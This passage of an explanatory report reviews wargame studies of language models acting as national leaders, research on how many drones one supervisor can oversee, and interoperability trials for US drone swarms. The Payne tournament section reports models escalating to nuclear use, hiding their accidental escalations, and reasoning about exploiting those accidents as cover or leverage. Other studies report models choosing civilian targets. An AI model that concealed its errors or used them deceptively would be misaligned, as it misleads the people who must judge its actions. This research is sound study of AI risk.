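RAND and CSIS tested different things, so RAND's result does not necessarily conflict with the calm first round at CSIS. RAND's players had autonomous systems that could act before people understood what was happening. CSIS varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, and then gave them time to talk. Purple followed a script, so two automated forces could not have escalated in response to each other. Experienced officials may well stay calm when they learn that their rival relies on AI, but their own drones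 could still open fire before they meet to discuss it.

### Language models in the role of governments

In the simulations below, each language model played a national leader or advised one, choosing from options that ranged from talks to nuclear war. None controlled a swarm, and the software that coordinates drones does a different job, often by very different methods. The simulations matter here mainly because armed forces are testing language models as planning aids, so a model could one day draft the orders that a swarm's supervisor carries out. They also provide rare data on what happens when automated decision-makers respond to one another over many turns.

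In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 27 and also send messages. A separate model then summarised the consequences before the next day began. The prompts (the written instructions and information given to the models) did not mention that the events were simulated.

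The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the scenario that began without any attack, the average daily score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that could predict these jumps.

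Nuclear strikes were rare, except with a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. About 7 percent of that version's actions were nuclear. The ordinary GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, while GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 per simulation in the scenario without an initial attack.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023. The average scores also depend on the weights given to different actions, under which five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear strike. Some of the fictional countries had instructions to change the world order, so part of the conflict was built into the scenario. Rivera and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

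*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on much of the overall response, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Simulated players described as pacifists made much the same choices as those described as aggressive sociopaths. Researchers who use models in place of human players could therefore overlook how a cautious officer might stop a crisis.

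### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that warnings based on the early simulations are premature. They repeated the scenario without an initial attack, using a small model, Mistral-7B, and made two changes that any user could make.

One was the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The average escalation score was 6.37 at a temperature of 1, 3.96 at 0.5, and 3.33 near zero. The other change was to the instructions. When the researchers told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average score fell to 2.76, 57 percent below the starting point, and nuclear strikes disappeared. Asking the model to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 percent. A 50-word summary of research on escalation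 cut it by only 8 percent.

Much of the escalation in such simulations therefore comes from how the user sets up the model. But the scores still rose during the 14 days under both of the most effective changes, reaching about 6.5 on the last day compared with 11.1 without them. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, which matters because a commander may not want a model that avoids escalation by giving up the border.

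If one sentence can make a model calmer, another can presumably make it more aggressive, and neither side in a crisis controls the instructions in the other's software. A lower temperature makes a model more predictable, but it also makes many copies more likely to give the same answer. If that answer is wrong, they will make the mistake together, like the drones with a shared flaw.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

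The most detailed simulation so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London. Payne set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a planned action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received a description of each action but not its numerical rank.

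The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead in territory won the game. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, after which the side with more territory won. The prompt for one scenario included a warning that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

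In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one aimed at a military target. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of all actions. Only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate.

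Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The simulation revealed the accident only to the side that suffered it, so the opponent saw just the more severe action.

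Accidents happened on 46 turns, about one in seven, and affected 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and attributed them to the other leader's character. In one game, GPT-5.2 explained Claude's accidental escalation as part of a consistent bias toward escalating.

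Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude reasoned that an earlier accident might give it cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, because the opponent would see both as parts of one plan. In another game, GPT-5.2 suggested that an accident had made it look willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could use this as leverage.

Full nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice by accident. In one accident, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The simulation raised the action by three steps, the most the rules allowed, and turned it into an attack on the enemy's capital and population. In the other, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below full nuclear war.

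This resembles the accidental escalation that theorists fear from autonomous weapons. Payne's results suggest that the danger continues after a malfunction if the side responsible chooses to stay silent and the other side assumes the worst.

But the design of the game explains much of this silence and suspicion. A severe action tended to win territory, so a model had something to lose by disowning it. The opponent had no evidence to tell an accident from an attack. An admission might not have helped, because the models' actions often didn't match their announcements. Gemini's matched only half the time, and those of GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, matched about 75 percent of the time. A real government whose drone had malfunctioned could support its explanation by, for example, grounding the rest of its drones or letting the other side inspect the wreckage.

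The tournament also had no matching set of games without accidents, so it can't show how much the accidents added to the escalation. Payne didn't run the game with human players either. People under the same rules might have used nuclear weapons more often than real leaders have, since the rules rewarded it and nobody would die.

### A model that seemed restrained until it had a deadline

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one of these, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and launched a tactical nuclear strike. Its stated reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

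GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to predict restraint. Before one of GPT-5.2's most severe attacks, Gemini cited its opponent's history of threats without action and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Even so, the change matters for testing military software, because a system can pass many trials under one set of conditions and behave quite differently under another. The deadline may be the most relevant condition for autonomous weapons, because a commander who expects to lose a swarm within minutes is under the same kind of pressure.

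The opponent also mattered. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A game between Claude and Gemini in the same scenario reached threats against cities within 16 turns. Testing each model only against itself would have been a poor guide to how the two would behave together, as theorists of interacting AI agents expected. But there were only 21 games, so most pairings occurred just once in a given scenario.

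### Would a language model choose an unlawful target?

Most of these simulations measure how far a conflict escalates but give little information about whom the attacks would kill. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the earlier eight-country simulation to study the choice of targets. Six fictional countries, all run by the same model, went through a 14-turn air conflict. The 30 actions available to them included strikes on military sites, sites with both civilian and military uses such as power stations and railways, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Deliberately attacking a civilian site breaks the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets.

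Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. At least one country attacked a civilian site in 16.7 percent of the runs with Google's Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 66.7 percent of those with Meta's Llama 3.1. The number of strikes on civilian sites did not differ significantly between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and Middle East settings. The attacks became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated a death toll for each civilian or mixed-use target from three past attacks on that type of target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Because they rest on so few cases, the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

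Such attacks were a small share of all decisions. Six countries taking three actions each per turn can take 252 actions in 14 turns. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian sites per run, though most of its runs included at least one. A commander planning to use the model for thousands of decisions would have to expect some unlawful suggestions and need someone to catch them.

The models in Drinkall's test chose from a list that included the words "refugee camp". Nobody labels what a drone's camera sees, so a drone might attack a refugee camp because its software mistook the tents for a military base. A model that never picked the wrong item from the list could still make that error.

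### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) uses a standard set of questions to compare how stable different models' choices are. Two of the researchers, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, had also worked on the CSIS games with human players. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that had to decide and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

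In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

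These rates look much lower than those in Payne's games, although one model, GPT-5.2, was in both studies. Part of the gap arises because Payne's headline figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear attack, and a two-player game of 15 turns has 30 chances for one. If each choice had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 44 percent of such games would include at least one. The rest of the gap may arise because Payne's models were trying to win a contest that rewarded escalation, while the models in the benchmark gave advice on a single decision.

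Asking the same question again often produced a different answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts about escalation, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a temperature of 1, so some of the variation comes from those choices, but advice about using force should not depend on the order in which the options are listed.

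The models' choices also depended on the details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country making the decision was North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues point out that it may be reasonable to give different countries different advice, and the benchmark has no correct answers to judge these differences against.

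They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. An American command that had tested its planning software only in English could not assume that a Japanese ally using it in Japanese would get the same advice.

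## Supervision experiments: how many machines one person can oversee

When software proposes a bad attack, the supervisor may be the last person who can stop it. Whether they notice depends partly on how many other vehicles need their attention at that moment. Researchers have studied this for more than twenty years, mostly in simulation.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively, has a standard formula:

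fan-out = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time one interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 10 seconds. While that drone flies alone, the supervisor can attend to 12 others and get back just as it needs help again. Fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, is therefore 120/10 + 1, or 13.

This overstates how many drones one person can supervise, because it assumes that they need help in turn. Thirteen drones taking turns would keep the supervisor constantly busy. If all 13 need help at once, the last one waits two minutes. Delays are common even without such a pile-up. If flying times and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, following an exponential distribution, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 24 seconds, even though the supervisor is idle about 15 percent of the time.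 A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers some 670 metres during that wait.

A low average workload doesn't rule out delays. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to handle objects, estimates that ten robots doing its test-tube task would occupy one operator 31 percent of the time, but notes that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they can wait for a response.

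In early experiments by Olsen and Wood, people directed simulated robots in a search. Using more than about eight robots brought little further benefit, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). Olsen and Wood suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task, and later work has supported them.

### Losing track before running out of time

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a headset that shows the supervisor a miniature city with the drones flying in it. Six experienced pilots each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, for seven minutes at a time. The drones mostly flew themselves, but a pilot could reroute one or take over its controls, for instance when it lost its satellite position.

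From interaction times in earlier trials and the rate of events they expected in the study, the researchers estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average. That gives a fan-out of 10.6. (Their 263 seconds run from one request to the next and so already include the interaction, which is why they don't add one.)

Three times in each session, the simulation paused with the display hidden, and the pilots answered questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score for knowing the state of their drones was 0.86 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. So the pilots had already lost track of a good deal at the fleet size the formula recommends. With few drones they replanned routes to finish sooner, but with 15 they mostly reacted to alerts. One licensed pilot described 5 drones as comfortable,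 10 as a stretch and 15 as something to do only in a simulator.

Total output still rose with fleet size. Multiplying the average number of inspection points per drone by the number of drones gives about 198 points for the smallest fleet, 382 for the middle one and 482 for the largest. A commander who looked only at output would choose 15 drones, and their supervisor would often not know what the drones were doing. Six pilots are too few to fix a precise limit. Position failures also became more frequent as the fleet grew, so pilots with more drones also had more failures to deal with.

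A swarm's size can also change during a mission, as drones crash or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. They did worse when the swarm grew by eight drones or more from one clip to the next than when its size stayed the same. When it shrank slightly, they still felt some of the strain of the larger swarm.

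Spotting a missing dot is very different from supervising an attack, and Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests. Still, the number of machines one person supervises is likely to grow suddenly in war. If one supervisor's station fails, a colleague may have to take over fifty drones during a fight.

### A hundred vehicles asking permission

Requests to attack need more thought than most interactions. Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 vehicles, each of which sends a request to attack once every 30 minutes, and takes 20 seconds over each decision. Deciding all the requests would take 2,000 seconds every half hour, 200 more than the supervisor has.

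The queue keeps growing as long as the vehicles find targets at this rate. After three hours it holds 60 requests, and a new one waits 20 minutes, by which time the truck in the picture has probably moved. Even ninety vehicles would need the supervisor's full attention, and the supervisor could keep up only if requests were evenly spaced and there were no breaks.

An armed force can cut the number of requests by having the software refer only doubtful targets to the operator. If half of all targets are doubtful, the operator's load falls to 33 seconds per minute. But the vehicles then carry out 50 attacks every half hour that nobody has reviewed, and whoever set the threshold for doubt, perhaps months earlier, made the judgment about those targets. The software could instead discard the doubtful targets and refer only the rest. A person would still approve every attack, but the force would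 miss some real targets.

Group approval saves more time. If one decision covers ten vehicles, the supervisor needs less than 7 seconds per minute. This saves time only because the software is left to identify each target, since checking all ten carefully would take the supervisor as long as before.

A US Africa Command system called Curtain Call already works roughly like this. Army Recognition reports that its sensors detect a hostile drone and alert an operator, whose approval launches a swarm of defensive drones. This is an easy case for group approval because the target is an incoming drone with nobody aboard. A single approval to attack vehicles in a town would cover many separate judgments about who is inside each one.

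Of these remedies, only adding supervisors keeps a person's attention on every target without giving up targets. Two supervisors would each have 33 seconds of work per minute, so a force that wanted them busy no more than half the time would need three. Adding supervisors would also reduce the saving in trained operators that made swarms attractive.

### The OFFSET field exercises

The most thorough field tests of one-person supervision came from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams brought small drones and ground robots to mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team's system and examines whether a single operator can command more than 150 vehicles.

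Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team's swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could order surveillance of a building, for example, and the software would choose vehicles with suitable cameras and plan their routes. In an Oregon State University release, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play.

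One person could manage so many machines because a single order could direct a group of them. On the busiest day, the commander began with a prepared plan of eight orders meant to send out all 91 real vehicles. The commander's workload depended more on the number of orders than on the number of vehicles. Both commanders said that picking vehicles one by one, instead of letting the software choose them, added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when told to launch only the simulated drones from a mix of real and simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

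Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise around them. Software used these readings to estimate their workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Across 12 shifts, about 3 percent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level. The share rose to 16 percent during a 35-minute period when important visitors were watching and the team kept as many vehicles moving as it could.

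The longest overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to about 30 simulated vehicles. Network faults could therefore strain a supervisor more than the number of vehicles did. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders even though position reports were arriving at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. If the vehicles had been armed, the supervisor could have approved an attack on a place that friendly vehicles had since entered.

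Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker, even though the commander's job consisted mostly of looking. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. That value stayed the same when the display filled up, so overload may have been more common than the workload figures suggest. On the other hand, stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

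There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards and told the commander what to do next. The figure of 100 counts vehicles used over a shift, including simulated ones. When the team deployed its largest force, 140 real vehicles, the two commanders shared the work. One thought sharing made the job easier, while the other found it harder because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what.

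Nobody had to make a real targeting decision either, because the "enemies" and "civilians" were printed codes that a camera could read and look up in a table, and the vehicles "neutralised" enemies by Bluetooth. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could add to the workload. Their results are good evidence that a trained person can direct about 100 vehicles through group orders, but don't show that the same person could judge 100 attacks.

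A photo caption in the Air National Guard's *184th Wing Point Defense Battle Lab tests autonomous drone swarms* (2026) describes companies coordinating up to 1,000 small drones through one operator at a Kansas range in May 2026. The caption gives no workload figures, and if all the drones follow one order, the operator makes no more decisions for 1,000 than for ten.

### Software that is nearly always right

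A supervisor with a long queue can also shorten it by approving requests with less thought. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, which is called automation bias. Crews of automated air defences have done so with fatal results. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two tendencies at the US Military Academy and among the general public. It warns that officers who need to decide quickly may hand decisions to software even when they know it introduces errors. It also cites Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

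This may be partly because wrong recommendations are rare, and it is hard to stay suspicious for hours without seeing one. If a supervisor takes 20 seconds per request and the software is right 99 times in 100, a wrong recommendation comes up about every 33 minutes on average. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, the average gap is more than five and a half hours.

Better software can reduce wrongful attacks even if it makes the supervisor less attentive. Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and the supervisor catches four out of five of them. One wrongful attack then gets through for every 100 recommendations. If better software is wrong only 1 percent of the time, but the supervisor relaxes and catches just one error in five, 0.8 get through. That is slightly fewer, but the supervisor now prevents only 0.2 wrongful attacks per 100 recommendations instead of 4. A government that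 defends the weapon by citing its human supervisor would be relying on a check that prevents few wrongful attacks.

### Returning to the task after a quiet period

A supervisor with too little to do may lose track of what the machines are doing and struggle to take over when something goes wrong, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) studied this problem with 28 participants and eight real robots, varying how teams of operators divided the work. Some overlap between operators' duties could give them flexibility and strengthen trust, so strict specialisation was not clearly the best arrangement. When the machines are weapons, overlap also creates a danger that each supervisor will assume the other has checked the target.

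The evidence is much weaker on recovering from long boredom than on overload. None of these experiments tested a long quiet period followed by a sudden surge of work, such as a night patrol on which nothing happens for six hours and then the supervisor receives firing requests from twenty drones. The *FleetScape* sessions lasted seven minutes. Some OFFSET shifts lasted three hours or more, but the commanders' estimated workload never fell low enough to count as underload.

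Two observations may help explain why recovery is slow. An early version of *FleetScape* automatically zoomed in on and followed any drone the pilot selected. Pilots took control faster but lost sight of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the zoom gentler. One OFFSET commander described the effort of answering someone in the room and then "re-submerging" into the virtual display.

Time spent catching up counts as interaction time, so it reduces fan-out. If the supervisor in the first example needs 40 seconds per drone instead of 10, because they must first work out what is happening, fan-out drops from 13 to 4. A swarm that a supervisor can manage when alert may therefore be far too large for the same person after a quiet night.

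### One operator and three attack drones

On 8 January 2026, US troops launched four small drones at a column of inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding in Florida. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that one drone acted as a "leader" and guided the other three to their targets. A defence official said that a single operator had commanded three types of armed drone through a common communication system, and that the drones struck almost simultaneously. When asked, the official did not say whether or how the swarm used artificial intelligence.

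The official account doesn't explain how the operator and the software divided the decisions. Auterion (2026), the company that supplied the coordinating software, says that the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software flew the drones, kept them in formation and out of each other's way, and steered them on the final approach. iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together* adds that the operator selected the targets on a screen. If so, a person chose all three targets, and the drones were not acting as autonomous weapons. At 20 seconds per target, the operator would have needed one minute to decide, so the test is little evidence of how one person would cope with a hundred requests.

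Three accounts of the test also leave it unclear whether the operator was an ordinary soldier or someone with inside knowledge of the software, which matters for the same reason as it did in OFFSET. Prus (2026) writes in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that members of the armed services conducted the test, whereas Auterion says they observed it and dates its announcement of the strike 13 January. The defence official told DefenseScoop that special operations forces, Marines and Air Force explosives specialists took part.

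The official account does not cover what the drones would have done if they had lost contact with the operator. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, each drone running Auterion's software continues its assigned task even if it loses the link completely. No account describes anyone cutting the link during the test to check this. If the description is right, an operator whose link was jammed after approving an attack could not call it off, even if a bus full of civilians stopped beside one of the tanks.

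## Field trials: making machines from different makers work together

One company's software coordinated all the drones in the Florida test. The Pentagon wants to combine aircraft, boats and ground vehicles from many companies, each with its own software. For one person to supervise them all, an orchestrator has to turn each order into tasks that every vehicle interprets the same way.

### Following one order to two vehicles

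The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, has given companies examples of the orders an orchestrator should handle. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes one for vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Suppose a boat and a small aerial drone from different makers are guarding a harbour, with Line Bravo running across its mouth, and a supervisor gives them that order.

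The orchestrator must first work out what each vehicle should do. For the boat, holding position could mean running its motor to stay in place against the current, or drifting to save battery. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if a threat crosses the line. The boat's software might respond by chasing the intruder, while the drone's software sends a report and keeps circling. The boat would then be without the drone's camera, even though each vehicle had done what its maker thought the order meant. To prevent this, the makers have to agree on when a task starts and ends, what a vehicle may do to complete it, and what cancels it.

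They also have to agree on who can give orders. The boat's maker may have technicians on the pier with their own control station. If a technician calls the boat in for repairs while the orchestrator is sending it to the line, and the boat obeys whichever order came last, it will turn back and forth between the two tasks. A rule that only one station has control at a time prevents this. But the boat may then ignore an order to stop from a supervisor who has handed over control.

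Next, the orchestrator puts the tasks into messages, and both vehicles have to read the same fields in the same units. If the orchestrator sends a speed limit of 10 knots as "10" and the boat reads it as 10 metres per second, the boat may travel at more than 19 knots.

The messages travel by radio, so the vehicles need compatible radios, the right encryption keys and a network with enough capacity. On a slow network, position reports arrive late. A boat moving at 30 knots covers about 15 metres per second, so a report that arrives 20 seconds late is wrong by about 300 metres.

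If the network fails altogether, each vehicle falls back on its lost-link behaviour, and two sensible behaviours can combine badly. Suppose the boat is too far out to reach the supervisor directly, so the drone relays its messages. An enemy jams the drone, which flies home because its maker chose that as the safest response. Without the relay, the boat loses contact too and carries on with its task, as its maker programmed it to do, and the supervisor can no longer stop it.

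The vehicles also send back what they detect, and the orchestrator combines their reports into one picture. This requires synchronised clocks, a common coordinate system and a way to decide whether two reports describe the same object. Suppose the boat's radar and the drone's camera both detect one fishing vessel, with typical errors (standard deviations) of 40 and 60 metres respectively, both north–south and east–west. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the orchestrator treats reports more than 100 metres apart as separate vessels, it will show this vessel as two about 38 percent of the time. It might then send a vehicle after a vessel that does not exist. Raising the limit to 200 metres cuts the error rate to about 2 percent, but the orchestrator may then merge two neighbouring vessels and label a fishing boat "hostile" because of the vessel beside it.

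Finally, the supervisor needs to know what happened to the order. A reply of "accepted" could mean that the boat received the message or that it has checked that it can do the task. DIU's guidance requires an orchestrator to give operators a realistic view of which links are working and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". An orchestrator that kept a boat's icon green for a minute after the boat lost contact would fail that requirement.

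### What the standards cover

NATO's STANAG 4586 covers the connection between a control station and an uncrewed aircraft. The station sends standard messages, and software specific to the aircraft translates them into the aircraft's own commands. The standard defines five levels of interoperability. At level 1, a user receives the aircraft's data indirectly, through someone else's equipment. At level 2, the user receives it directly. Level 3 adds control of the camera or other payload, level 4 adds control of the flight, and level 5 adds launch and landing. An aircraft can therefore comply with the standard while giving an ally only a video feed.

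The US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture covers the interface inside an aircraft between mission software, which decides how to carry out a task, and the software that flies the aircraft. The Air Force wants it for its "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. With this government-owned interface, the Air Force can replace one company's mission software without having another company redesign the jet. General Atomics and Anduril built the first of these aircraft, and Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supplied early mission software for them.

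The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture divides the software on uncrewed boats and submarines into parts, such as navigation and mission management, and defines the messages those parts exchange. In principle, the Navy could buy a better navigation program from a new supplier and keep the rest of the software.

Common formats reduce the work of translation. Ten types of vehicle with ten different formats make 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own translator. If the ten makers instead translate into one common format, they need only ten translators. But the Air Force, Navy and NATO standards cover different boundaries, so an orchestrator that commands aircraft and boats together still has to translate between the standards.

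Even a message that meets the standard can mislead. One aircraft may report its height above sea level and another its height above the idealised surface used in satellite navigation, and the two surfaces can be up to about 100 metres apart. A standard can include a field for the type of height, but the field helps only if the receiving software uses it.

Confidence scores are harder to reconcile. Suppose drones from two companies each report that a truck is hostile with 70 percent confidence. If the truck was equally likely to be hostile or harmless beforehand and the two readings are independent, the combined probability that it is hostile is about 84 percent. A decision rule that requires 80 percent would then allow an attack. But perhaps only one company tested its software and found that it was right 70 percent of the time at that score. The other company's score may be a raw output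 unrelated to whether this truck is hostile, in which case the probability is still 70 percent and the swarm should hold fire. Checking the message format would not reveal the problem, because both drones sent a number between 0 and 100 in the correct field.

An inspector can check fields and units by reading the messages. But finding out whether two companies mean the same thing by 70 percent requires testing their software on the same targets, and retesting whenever either company updates it.

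### Replicator and its connecting software

In August 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles within two years to counter China's larger forces. On 20 November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) chose seven companies to develop software to connect the vehicles, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024).

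Four of them, Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat, won contracts under ORIENT (Opportunistic, Resilient and Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology), which covered communications. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero won contracts under ACT (Autonomous Collaborative Teaming), which covered coordinating hundreds or thousands of vehicles. In the harbour example, ORIENT would keep the boat and the drone in contact, and ACT would divide the work between them. Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts* reports that 119 companies competed for ORIENT and 132 for ACT, and that DIU did not disclose the contracts' value or timetable.

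DIU wanted the vehicles to keep working together when communication links were slow, intermittent or broken. Its announcement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, describes software that would connect long-distance communications to local networks among the vehicles, so that a group could keep operating if one route failed.

DIU's deputy director, Aditi Kumar, said in Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* that DIU would demonstrate the integration itself, and it named none of the seven companies as integrator. She explained that DIU needed government-owned architectures because it was buying the software separately from the vehicles, and that some vehicles might need hardware changes. This arrangement made the Pentagon less dependent on any one supplier, but it left a government office to find faults between many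 companies' products in the nine months before the deadline. More than 30 hardware and software companies already had Replicator contracts, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024).

The Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems by August 2025 instead of the thousands it had targeted, according to a Congressional Research Service review cited in WTMA's *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025). When DefenseScoop (2025) asked for the results, several military spokespeople gave none. In November the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command.

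Some vehicles were too expensive or too slow to make, so the shortfall alone does not prove that the connecting software failed. But according to Responsible Statecraft's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them, and had trouble connecting the new vehicles to existing command systems. Some of the vehicles were unfinished when officials selected them, and some existed only as a concept, so they could not yet be tested with other machines.

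### The drone-boat tests of 2025

Accounts of the US Navy's 2025 tests off California describe in more detail what can go wrong, though much of the information comes from anonymous sources.

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's command software. More than a dozen stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews worked through the night, towing boats to shore until nine the next morning.

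Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril responded to the wider reporting on its failures in a blog post, where it wrote "We do fail … a lot" and described failure as part of development.

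Idling is a reasonable safeguard for one boat on open water, but when more than a dozen boats idle at once among other traffic, each becomes an obstacle. A maker that tested this safeguard on a single boat might never have noticed the problem.

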